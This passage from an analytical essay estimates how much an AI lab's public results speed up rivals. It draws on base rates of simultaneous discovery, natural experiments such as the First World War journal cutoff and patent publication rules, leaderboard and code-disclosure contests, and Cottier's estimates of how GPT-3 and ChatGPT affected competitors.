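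Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for "twin" papers by finding pairs that later authors habitually cite side by side in the same parenthesis. He found 10,927 pairs, or fewer than four for every 10,000 papers. But the method counts a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three later papers that cite both. As Hill and Stein note, it can't find a twin whose authors abandoned it or whose rival took most of the citations.

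The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to file. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, and Clancy divides that number by about 6.3 million successful applications to get 0.02%. Clancy counts every decision as a real case of simultaneous invention, which is generous. But the data leave out inventors who see a rival's product and never file, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people were working on the same thing.

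### How long until somebody else finds it

These counts show how often two groups coincide, but not how long the others would have taken on their own. Clancy gets from one to the other by imagining a scientist who drops an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is $p$ in each following year, the chance that nobody has done so after $t$ years is

$$(1-p)^t.$$

This is the constant hazard rate again, for everyone else in the field combined instead of for one lab.

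| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 75% | 0.1% | 0% | 6 months |

Clancy uses 2–3% as the rate of independent discovery for ordinary research and 10% as a possible rate for important ideas. If a project takes two years and the 2–3% is the chance over that whole period, 74–82% of ideas would still have no independent match after 20 years. The yearly chance would have to be 75% for an independent match to have even odds of appearing within six months, the sort of gap people discuss in AI.

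The calculation underestimates how often protein structures would be rediscovered. Hill and Stein measured a 2.9% risk over the few months between upload and publication, not over a whole year. If those months average four, the yearly chance is about 8%, and only 17% of structures would still be unsolved after 20 years. This assumes that rivals are as likely to appear years later as when the first team was finishing. They may be less likely, because a new technique or a fresh sample can bring several teams to the same protein at once.

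Patents suggest a slower rate. Clancy estimates that later applicants reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a decade, or 0.8% a year, based on applications that examiners rejected because an earlier patent already covered the invention. He puts little weight on this number because some of those applicants may have copied the invention, and many other people who reinvented something would have found the earlier patent and never applied. Any direct measure of rediscovery has the same problem, unless something such as a war kept people from hearing of each other's results.

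An average also hides how much ideas differ. Suppose a tenth of ideas each have a 25% chance per year of being found independently, and the rest have a 0.5% chance. The average is still about 3%, and 81% of all ideas are still unfound after 20 years. But others would find half of the popular tenth within two and a half years. A lab that announced one of those popular ideas would save its rivals far less time than the average suggests.

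### Ideas that look important in advance

The goals of frontier AI labs probably belong in the popular tenth. The best evidence that popular ideas attract more rivals also comes from proteins. In a companion study that Clancy describes, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would earn, using only information available before the work began, such as how many papers had already covered the protein and whether it occurs in humans. The proteins with the highest predictions drew far more teams. The busiest group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Because the predictions use only earlier information, they can't reflect fame that came from the race itself.

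More important projects were also more likely to lose a race. Hill and Stein examined a subsample in which the loser had only recently uploaded when the rival published, and one of the teams got into *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. The chance of losing there was 8.1% instead of 2.9%. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed about a very promising project of this kind put the chance at 27% on average. Evidently, scientists in a competitive field can greatly overestimate how close their rivals are, and people at AI labs may be doing the same when they say their rivals are close.

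*Competition in Science* also found that the most-cited scientists were the most likely to have lost a discovery to somebody else. According to Clancy, this holds after accounting for how many papers they had written.

Clancy concludes that discoveries are most likely to go unmade for a long time when their importance becomes clear only afterward. Any lab could see that a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was worth pursuing. In 2017, by contrast, the transformer was a better way to translate text, and few people foresaw how much others would build on it. Without Google's paper, the wait for an equivalent might have been longer than the design's later fame suggests.

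Having many competitors makes nearly simultaneous discoveries likely only once the problem is within reach. Generations of mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was important, and many tried to prove it, but for more than 150 years nobody succeeded.

### Searching citations for twins

With large citation databases, researchers can look for multiples among breakthroughs alone. Li and colleagues start from the disruption index, a measure of how far a paper replaces the work it builds on:

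$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ is the number that cite both, and $N_k$ is the number that cite only the references. Li and colleagues argue that a high $D$ mostly means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. They took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a $D$ above 0.2, and counted papers as multiples if they displaced the same reference. For example, papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both displaced Kurt Gödel's paper on incompleteness.

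Li and colleagues found a long tail, with a few references that many papers had displaced. Groups this large would be extremely rare if every discovery had the same average number of independent discoverers, because group sizes would then follow a Poisson distribution. They found the same pattern in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in the protein data. The long tail fits the evidence that rivals crowd onto some problems and neglect others. It gives weaker support to their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable, because two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery, and the later one may have learned from the earlier. For example, they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data before they finished their model.

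The disruption index also gives misleadingly low scores to twins that cite each other. In November 1974, teams under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, on the same day, and each team's paper cites the other. Later papers that cite both therefore count toward $N_j$, as if one discovery had extended the other, and both papers score near the bottom of the index. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) avoids this by training a model on the whole citation network. The model assigns each paper two vectors, or lists of numbers, one for the work it drew on and one for the work that followed. True twins should have almost identical "future" vectors because later researchers use them in the same way.

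Among 332,518 physics papers, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs from the same year whose future vectors were closest to each other. They read the 80 papers in these pairs with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 mention an independent counterpart, and another 30 belong to discoveries that the same authors spread over several papers. So the method is good at finding papers that play the same role in later research, but fewer than half of those they checked were independent discoveries.

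### Are simultaneous discoveries rarer in AI?

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the same technique to 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics. If so, a quick match between AI labs would be stronger grounds for suspecting influence than one between physicists.

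The count begins with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year with very similar future vectors. Most of these pairs look similar only because the data are sparse. For example, one pair on unrelated subjects has a similarity of 0.999. Huang removes pairs with a shared author, then pairs in which either paper has fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers, which leaves 334. Both papers belong to a recognizable topic in 162 of those pairs, and they share a topic in only four.

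These numbers are hard to compare with those for physics, because Kim and colleagues chose their pairs by a different rule and did not estimate how common simultaneous discovery is. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of filter. Kim and colleagues' candidates come to 5.5 pairs per 100 papers. Huang's 162 pairs, out of 22,302 papers with usable vectors, come to 0.7 per 100, about an eighth of the physics figure. But the unfiltered ICLR pool has almost 400 times as many pairs per paper as the physics data, and the 975 pairs that passed Huang's separate citation check of the whole pool come to 4.4 per 100 papers, close to the physics figure.

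Huang's check can miss independent discoveries because it accepts a pair only if many later papers cite both and neither paper cites the other. The two J/ψ papers would fail, as would many of the physics twins that Kim and colleagues confirmed by looking for acknowledgments of the other work. Researchers who learn of a rival's result just before publishing usually add a citation as a courtesy, and the check would then treat their paper as a follow-up.

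Twins are also missed if later papers cite only one of them. Suppose two groups publish the same training method in the same month, and everybody cites only the better-known group. The other paper never gets the three citations it needs from within ICLR, so the pair isn't counted. This is especially likely for recent papers, which have had less time to be cited, and more than half of the submissions date from 2024 and 2025. Papers at other conferences, such as "Attention Is All You Need", are left out altogether.

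Huang's check confirmed only one pair of papers on a shared topic. One is about learning which measurements of an object matter when a robot has to fit it into something, and the other is a benchmark for safe manipulation with robotic hands. Judging by their titles, they do not report the same discovery.

One explanation Huang offers for the low count is that AI researchers post their papers online long before a conference, so a group that might have made the same discovery reads about it first and cites it. This applies Merton's claim about the effect of an announcement to a field where announcements come very early. If the explanation is correct, few twin discoveries will appear in the literature even when many groups are close behind.

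Companies' unpublished work is even harder to count. A biologist has to upload a protein structure before publishing it, and the upload date stays on record even if a rival publishes first. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such obligation, so if a lab already has a technique working when a competitor announces it, but never writes a paper about it, the lab will not appear in any citation study.

### What to do with a base rate

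These counts can still provide a starting estimate. The 8.1% for high-profile protein races is probably the most relevant figure for a well-defined goal that several strong teams want to reach. If it too covers about four months, it corresponds to roughly 22% a year, or even odds that another team makes the same discovery within about three years. Frontier AI labs may be much closer to each other than that, since they use similar methods and chips and hire from one another. But none of the counts covers a field like this, so raising the estimate from 22% to 75% would require evidence about the labs themselves.

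If the chance of an independent match is 22% a year, the chance of one within six months is about 12%. If a lab does match a rival that quickly, either the announcement probably helped or the race was more crowded than the starting estimate assumed, and we can't tell which from the base rate. We also can't use it to date a particular rival's result, because it averages over projects that were nearly finished and projects that nobody had begun. For GPT-5.5, the anonymous source who said that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model is better evidence of the counterfactual date than the data on all 67,297 protein projects.

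## Experiments in which rivals' results were hidden or revealed

Evidence from release dates and base rates is limited because nobody assigned the news at random. The lab that hears first about a breakthrough may also have the best staff and the most chips, so it might have been quick anyway. Sometimes a war, a new law or a coin toss decides who learns of a result and when. The people who didn't hear then show roughly when the others would have got the result without the news, which nobody can observe more directly.

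The studies below include natural experiments, in which an outside event determined who saw rivals' results, and randomized trials, in which the researchers did. They also differ a lot in what the informed people received. Some saw only a rival's score, while others got the complete method.

### Science divided by the First World War

In 1914 scientists in the Allied countries lost most of their contact with colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured how long journals took to reach Harvard, using the entry stamps its librarians put on them. The German *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Delivery of the British journal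 *Nature* slowed only from 10 days to 27.

In a sample of 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930, the share of citations going to recent work from the other side soon fell by about 85%, relative to work from the author's own country. Most scientists probably hadn't seen the new papers. If they had been withholding citations out of spite, citations to the enemy's prewar papers should have fallen too, and they didn't.

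The two sides' research topics also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles with latent semantic analysis, which treats words as related if they tend to appear in the same contexts. After 1914, the similarity between a paper's title and the closest recent title from the enemy side fell by 0.47 standard deviations, again relative to titles from home. The result hardly changed when they left out chemistry, where weapons research might have led the two sides to study different things.

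Scientists who lost touch did not all keep working on the same problems, as they would have if all discovery were parallel. News of each other's work had evidently influenced which topics they chose. It's less clear how often the two sides would have made the same discoveries independently, because the comparison covers papers from the same year or the previous four. It therefore includes replies and extensions as well as independent work, and the replies would disappear as soon as the journals stopped arriving.

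Iaria and colleagues tested whether isolation slowed research by following 8,734 university scientists and comparing fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that hadn't. Before the war, for example, 32% of American biochemists' citations to the most important research were to work from the other side, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists. The result holds after controlling for combat and deaths in each country. Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%.

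If the number of papers is a fair measure of speed, work that took eight months with foreign journals took twelve without them. Only part of this large slowdown can be a demonstration effect, because the journals contained methods, data and proofs as well as the news that somebody had succeeded. Scientists in neutral countries went on citing foreign research as before, so some of the news could have spread through them even where the journals were unavailable.

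### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) studied how the Soviet Union's collapse affected American mathematicians, and Clancy draws on their account of how far the two communities had diverged. From the 1930s, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow. One of its students, Vladimir Arnold, later started the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than you would expect from their numbers.

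When contact resumed, American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, and he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

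People retell this story because a twenty-year delay is striking, so the delay can't be taken as typical. Diaconis was also already trying to solve his problem. He lacked technique, which an announcement without a method would not have supplied. The divergence is good evidence that isolated communities go in different directions, though a great teacher in Moscow could have drawn students into probability whatever the Americans were doing.

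It is also unclear whether isolation held American mathematics back much overall. According to Clancy, neither the total number of papers nor the citations to them changed much after the Soviet collapse. He suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that both sides had found them independently. Only the second would be parallel discovery, and we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

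### Patent applications made public after 18 months

Before late 2000, the US patent office generally kept an application secret until it granted the patent. For applications filed from November 29, 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act moved publication to 18 months after the first filing. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) reports that this brought publication forward by about two years. Inventors who filed just before that date should have been much like those who filed just after it.

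In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) counted how often examiners later cited each patent as a reason to reject other applicants' claims as obvious or not new. They first compared patents filed within a month of the change by inventors who sought protection only in the United States. Examiners at the American office cited patents filed under the new rule in this way about 10–13% less often, and European examiners did so 5–10% less often. Two other methods gave similar results, and the estimated reductions ranged from 2.9% to 14.3% overall.

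Learning about an invention two years sooner stopped some people from duplicating it, but at least six-sevenths of the overlap remained. Some inventors must have filed during the 18 months when the first application was secret, and others never searched the published ones. Applicants also tend to start with broad claims that they are prepared to narrow, as Clancy points out, and those claims will overlap with older patents however early the office publishes applications.

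Hegde and colleagues also found that under the rule, closely similar patents overlapped less, while distant but related patents overlapped more. Inventors seem to have responded by moving away from areas that others had claimed and borrowing more from distant work.

Whether anyone invented faster is harder to establish. *Measuring Value of Patent Disclosure* (2018), a blog post on research into the rule, reports that citations came faster and in greater numbers. Lück and colleagues list several studies with the same finding, including Baruffaldi and Simeth's *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (2020). But an inventor can't cite an application that is still secret, so publishing it two years earlier will bring citations forward even if later inventions arrive no sooner.

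Patents are also a poor guide to how AI labs respond to a rival's results. A patent owner can stop others from using the invention, which gives competitors a legal reason to work on something else. An AI lab that sees a competitor's new model usually faces no such obstacle and has a strong commercial reason to match it.

### Seeing the score and seeing the code

In a contest, researchers can control much more precisely what rivals learn. Boudreau and Lakhani ran one on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for prizes, and reported it in *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015). The task, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that annotates genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The researchers randomly assigned the 733 people who signed up to three groups of equal size, balanced for skill, and gave them two weeks.

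In one group, entrants could see each other's scores and ranks but not each other's code. In another, anyone could open the full code of every submission as soon as it came in. In the third, code was hidden for the first week and open for the second. Boudreau and Lakhani used this third group mainly as a check, and its results supported the comparison between the other two.

| | Scores only | Scores and code |
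|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 33 |
| Submissions per active entrant | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Hours worked, as reported by entrants | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Distinct technical approaches | 27 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 11 |

Both groups saw the scores, so the contest measures how much a method helps people who already know what their rivals have achieved. It helped strong entrants a great deal. With open code, the entrant at the 90th percentile finished six points behind the best, after fewer attempts and less work. With scores only, the entrant at that percentile finished 24 points behind, even though the best score was lower. Most entrants in that group could see that somebody was well ahead of them but couldn't close the gap in the time they had. The median entrant did no better with the code than without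 it, perhaps because improving another person's program takes some skill.

The result is less certain than the number of participants, 733, might suggest. Only one group worked under each set of rules, and with open code one excellent submission can raise the scores of everyone who copies it. The top scores might have been quite different if the best programmer had been in the other group. The prizes also differed. With open code, half the money went to people whose earlier work the winners had used, so entrants may have worked less because winning paid less.

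Open code also narrowed the search. Entrants tried 19 combinations of techniques instead of 27. The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogs trials of innovation policy, reports that their scores rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the maximum. It concludes in its policy summary that early disclosure is probably more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that secrecy may work better when nobody has one, because secrecy leads people to test a wider variety of ideas. Rivals who copy the first method that works will catch up sooner, but they may take longer to find a better one.

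### Leaderboards

A jump at the top of a leaderboard is the closest thing to a pure demonstration in any of these studies. Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, shows every team's score in a public ranking during the contest. When one team pulls ahead, the others learn that a better score is attainable but not how to attain it.

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and prizes averaging about $30,000. It compared the number of submissions shortly before and shortly after a team noticeably raised the top score. On average, submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the rest submitted about 4% less. Both effects in Choi's model, encouragement and discouragement, therefore appeared in the same contests.

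If submissions are a fair measure of progress, the multiplier $k$ for a top team was about 1.05, and a team that would otherwise have needed 100 days saved about five. Even this estimate may be too high, because Lemus and Marshall identified the top teams by where they finished, and a team that happened to work harder after the jump was more likely to finish near the top. The top teams may also include the team that made the jump.

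Lemus and Marshall also built a model of how teams decide whether to continue, fitted it to the contest data and used it to simulate the same contests without a leaderboard. Submissions fell by about 21%, but the best score fell by only 1.7%. The extra submissions evidently improved the best score very little, which is a reason to be careful about inferring time saved from increased effort. In about a fifth of the simulated contests, the best score was higher without a leaderboard.

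They then ran a randomized trial with 220 students in 44 small contests, each with five invited players, ten days and a $50 gift card for the winner. The half of the contests that had a leaderboard received about 32 more submissions each (roughly 39 against 8), and their average best score was about 0.22, compared with 0.16 in the others. These effects are far larger than the model's, but students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback, even on their own entries. Students who can't tell whether an attempt was any good have little reason to make another, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from seeing rivals' scores.

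Timing may matter as well. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026), a theoretical paper, finds that players' total effort is highest when the contest hides all successes during an early phase and then reveals them immediately. News that arrives too early can reduce total effort.

### From contests to AI labs

Some differences between AI labs and these contestants make the effect larger, and others make it smaller. A Kaggle team has to submit its work publicly to find out how well it does on the hidden data, and Lemus and Marshall found no sign that teams saved their best entries for a strategic moment. A lab can test its models privately and choose when to announce them. If news of a model leaks before its launch, as it did with Mythos, comparing full secrecy with full openness will overstate the effect of the launch itself.

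The money involved could make news of a rival's result either more or less valuable to an AI lab. In the Kaggle model, a leaderboard raised participation most where each submission was expensive relative to the prize, because a wasted attempt then costs more. Training a leading AI model is extremely expensive, and a lab that knows an approach works can avoid paying for several that don't. But a lab that expects billions in revenue may try the approach before anyone else has shown that it works. A company with chips to use and customers to win is also probably harder to discourage than a hobbyist.

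The TopCoder result suggests that rivals catch up much more slowly when a lab shows what its model can do but keeps the method secret than when it reveals both. The difference is probably smaller among the leading labs, which are more evenly matched than the programmers were and can infer part of a method from the product.

For a rival that would need a year without the news, the leaderboard multiplier of 1.05 implies a saving of about 17 days. The wartime figure implies a saving of four months, from twelve to eight. The leaderboard figure counts only a little extra work by people who had already entered the contest, while the wartime figure includes the effect of everything in the journals, much of which a secretive lab would never publish. When a lab announces a result without explaining it, a rival already working hard on the same approach might save an amount of time between these two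 figures.

Neither figure covers a rival that hasn't yet decided what to work on. Kaggle teams had already chosen their problem when the top score jumped, but a release can still lead a lab to move staff to an approach it has neglected, which could save it much more than four months.

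## Estimates from trends and expert judgement: GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In early 2020, Google and its sister company DeepMind had not yet fully committed to building very large language models. On May 28, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and chips to build something similar, but neither had published anything like it.

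The most explicit estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up rival labs comes from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a series of Rethink Priorities reports on GPT-3 and eight similar models. One report in the series, *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, counts a model as GPT-3-like if its developers trained it to predict text using at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took.

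DeepMind was the first to follow, with the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which finished training in December 2020. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. For most followers, the main obstacle was compute. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and Meta's about $1.7 million, partly because chips had become more efficient. DeepMind and Google could have paid the higher price, but in Cottier's judgment they lacked the insight that these models were so useful and that making them larger improved them so predictably.

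### Eleven months ahead of the trend

Cottier first asked when an informed observer, just before GPT-3 came out, would have expected a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. His three methods gave very different answers.

The first method extended the average trend in training compute, using Epoch AI's data. The result depends on which models the trend includes, so Cottier tried five trend lines and weighted them.

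| Trend line | Date it reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | October 2021 | 17 | 40% |
| Language models, recent large-scale era | February 2021 | 9 | 20% |
| All models, whole deep-learning era | February 2023 | 33 | 20% |
| All models, recent large-scale era | October 2026 | 75 | 10% |
| Largest models only | March 2022 | 22 | 10% |

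The weighted average is about 25 months. The line that reaches GPT-3's compute only in October 2026 has a small weight but adds 7.5 of those months. Without it, the average is about 19 months.

But GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time, and such models usually use more compute than the trend predicts. Cottier noticed that language models using about ten times as much compute as the trend were common. One was Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020 that used about a third as much compute as GPT-3. So his second method was to find when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was in late July 2020, only two months after the GPT-3 paper.

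This answer depends heavily on the tenfold allowance. On the main trend for language models, compute grows about sixfold a year, so it takes 15 months to grow tenfold, and the allowance cuts the delay from 17 months to two. With a threefold allowance, the delay would be about ten months. With a much larger one, GPT-3 would have arrived later than expected. In 2016 a Google translation system used more than 300 times the trend's level of compute, and Cottier excluded it as an outlier.

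The third method was to ask an expert, a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. The researcher told Cottier that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier treated this as an estimate of 12 months, though he acknowledged that the researcher wasn't directly addressing when people had expected GPT-3.

He gave the average trend a weight of 30%, the upper edge of the trend 50% and the researcher's remark 20%:

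$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 7.5 + 1.0 + 2.4 = 10.9 \text{ months}.$$

Most of the total comes from the average trend, even though Cottier trusted the upper edge more. Other reasonable weights would give quite different estimates.

| Average trend (25 months) | Upper edge (2 months) | Researcher (12 months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 10.9 months |
| One third | One third | One third | 13 months |
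| 50% | 30% | 20% | 15.5 months |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 6.3 months |
| 0% | 71% | 29% | 4.9 months |

The last row drops the average trend and keeps the other two in the same proportion to each other. You might well prefer it if you think nobody in 2020 expected the leading lab to build an average model.

Cottier's 90% interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Two of his three estimates, 2 and 25, fall outside it. He put a margin of 10 months on each estimate, and combining those margins as if the errors were independent gives about 6 months either way. But 10 months is one standard deviation of his trend predictions (leaving out the 75), which covers about two-thirds of cases on a bell curve. A 90% margin would be about 16 months on each estimate, making the combined interval roughly 1 to 21 months. The errors are also correlated because the first two methods use the same data, and Cottier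 says the interval should probably be wider for this reason.

### From "early" to "time saved"

Even if GPT-3 was exactly 11 months early, it did not necessarily save its rivals 11 months. The figure compares GPT-3 with what observers expected of the field, not with what any particular rival would otherwise have done. If every competitor had ignored GPT-3, it would still have been 11 months early but would have saved them no time.

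To get from one to the other, we have to assume something about the rival. Suppose DeepMind would otherwise have reached GPT-3's level exactly when the trend predicted, 11 months after the paper. It actually finished training Gopher after seven months, so it saved four. Under this assumption,

$$\text{time saved} = \text{months ahead of the trend} - \text{months the rival took}.$$

With Cottier's range of 5 to 17 months, DeepMind saved between −2 and 10 months.

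Four months is probably an overestimate, because the trend is based on publication dates and labs finish training some time before they publish. Cottier guesses that evaluating GPT-3 and writing the paper took about three months. On that schedule, a model due for publication in April 2021 would have finished training in January, only one month after Gopher. The South Korean company Naver was the first rival to announce a GPT-3-like model, a year after OpenAI, so by the same calculation it saved no time.

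The assumption could be wrong in either direction. DeepMind had more money than most developers and might have moved faster than the trend without any news from OpenAI, or it might have remained unconvinced for years. We can't tell from later data which trend line was right, because GPT-3 may itself have changed how much other companies spent on training.

### Six months for DeepMind and Google

Cottier separately guessed that knowing of GPT-3's existence sped up work on larger language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

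He lowered the 11-month figure for two reasons. Interest in language models had been growing at the top labs since 2018, which the compute trends did not fully reflect. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

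The best evidence of an effect comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper. Irving told Cottier that people who later worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind responded to GPT-3, then, but had not started because of it. Irving didn't estimate the speed-up in months or say whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or something people had heard earlier. Irving had also come to DeepMind from OpenAI, and researchers take their interests with them when they change jobs, so even DeepMind's early start may not have been wholly independent.

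The evidence is weaker for Google. Turc thought that somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI, but couldn't tell whether Google would have made it a priority. On this account, GPT-3 could have saved Google several years or a few weeks.

Only the anonymous researcher's testimony gives a length of time, "about a year". Cottier counted it twice, first in the 11 months he started from and again as support for the six-month guess. It had little weight in the 11-month estimate, but the double counting matters because there is so little other evidence.

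Cottier also used six months as the estimate of how long anybody else would have taken to build a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published. The wide intervals allow both estimates to be true, but six months can't be a good central estimate for both. If GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished Gopher in June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. But if somebody else would have matched GPT-3 within six months, they would have done it by November 2020, which is before DeepMind finished Gopher even after seeing GPT-3.

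The figure also includes the effect of information OpenAI published, as well as the pure demonstration effect. The GPT-3 paper described the model's design and training settings. In January 2020, OpenAI had published a paper on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more compute, data and parameters. Four months before GPT-3 appeared, a competitor could have learned from it that a much larger model was worth building.

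Still, Cottier's other guesses suggest that strong labs gained more from the news than they would have from the code. He estimates that if OpenAI had released its training code, Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner, while EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, would have finished its largest model two months sooner. Access to code helped strong entrants enormously in the TopCoder contest, but those programmers had already committed to the task and had only two weeks. Google and DeepMind had plenty of engineers who could write training code once their leaders wanted a bigger model.

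Publicity may have mattered as well. OpenAI deliberately wrote a dull paper and skipped its usual blog post, and for about six weeks few people searched for GPT-3 online. Searches surged in mid-July, after early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December. Its leaders had five months to act before training began if the paper convinced them, or less than four if the excitement in July did. Either timeline is feasible, since Meta later took only 78 days from the start of its project to a trained OPT-175B, though with better tools.

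The six-month guess is a plausible estimate of how much time GPT-3 saved labs that were able to build large language models but weren't convinced they were worth building. The leading labs in 2026 are already convinced, so a demonstration would have to change their minds about something else to save them as much time.

### Delayed papers

Both OpenAI and DeepMind held back their results, so the publication dates give a misleading picture of how far apart they were.

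| Model | Finished training | Paper published | Cottier's estimate of the avoidable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October 2019 (his guess) | May 2020 | 4 months |
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | 9 months |

DeepMind's Gopher came 19 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 if we compare the papers, and 14 months after if we compare when the models were trained. Gopher finished training seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. By the summer of 2021, Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, had been finished for half a year, but anyone looking at public releases would have thought that DeepMind had nothing to match GPT-3.

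This also weakens one of Cottier's arguments against parallel discovery. He considered whether another developer had a similar model almost ready in May 2020 and withheld it after OpenAI published first, to do something more original. He judged this less than 50% likely, because the extra research would probably have taken under six months and no such paper appeared in that time. But DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, so six months without a paper is poor evidence that a lab has no similar model.

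OpenAI delayed the paper partly to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. A senior OpenAI employee who described the decision to the researcher Toby Shevlane played down the benefit: "But it's months, it doesn't really count." If competitors would have responded equally fast to an earlier paper, the four-month wait held them back by at most four months, which isn't trivial compared with a total effect of six months.

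The same employee described the fear that somebody else would publish first while OpenAI waited. Nobody announced a comparable model until a year after the paper. Like the structural biologists who overestimated their risk of losing a race, people at OpenAI may have thought their rivals were closer than they were. But the competition was real, since DeepMind was already scaling up.

### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

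OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two months later, Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until early 2021, published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Christiano had helped develop the method as safety research, and he was responding to critics who thought it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

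One of those critics, Oliver Habryka, replied in the comments that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Habryka's best guess was that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

Christiano disagreed with both claims. He thought that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have worked almost as well, and that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Without ChatGPT, he argued, something else would eventually have made them notice, probably GPT-4. He suggested asking instead how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

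The distinction between a release gap and time saved also applies to money. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT caused companies to invest an extra $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect on its own, then the earlier launch added only about $3 billion. By the same reasoning, it saved a rival at most three and a half months.

But GPT-4 might not have had the same effect. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success partly to its simple chat interface, and OpenAI could have sold GPT-4 only to software developers, as it first did with GPT-3. The public might then have kept underestimating language models for much longer. Christiano's argument is strongest if OpenAI, or someone else, would soon have released a good free chatbot anyway.

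Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside large companies, and put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion. Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised a total that large by $10 billion, or 2–5%. Another commenter found the total implausible and guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion combined. An extra $10 billion would be a much bolder claim if the total were that small.

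### A rival's time and the field's

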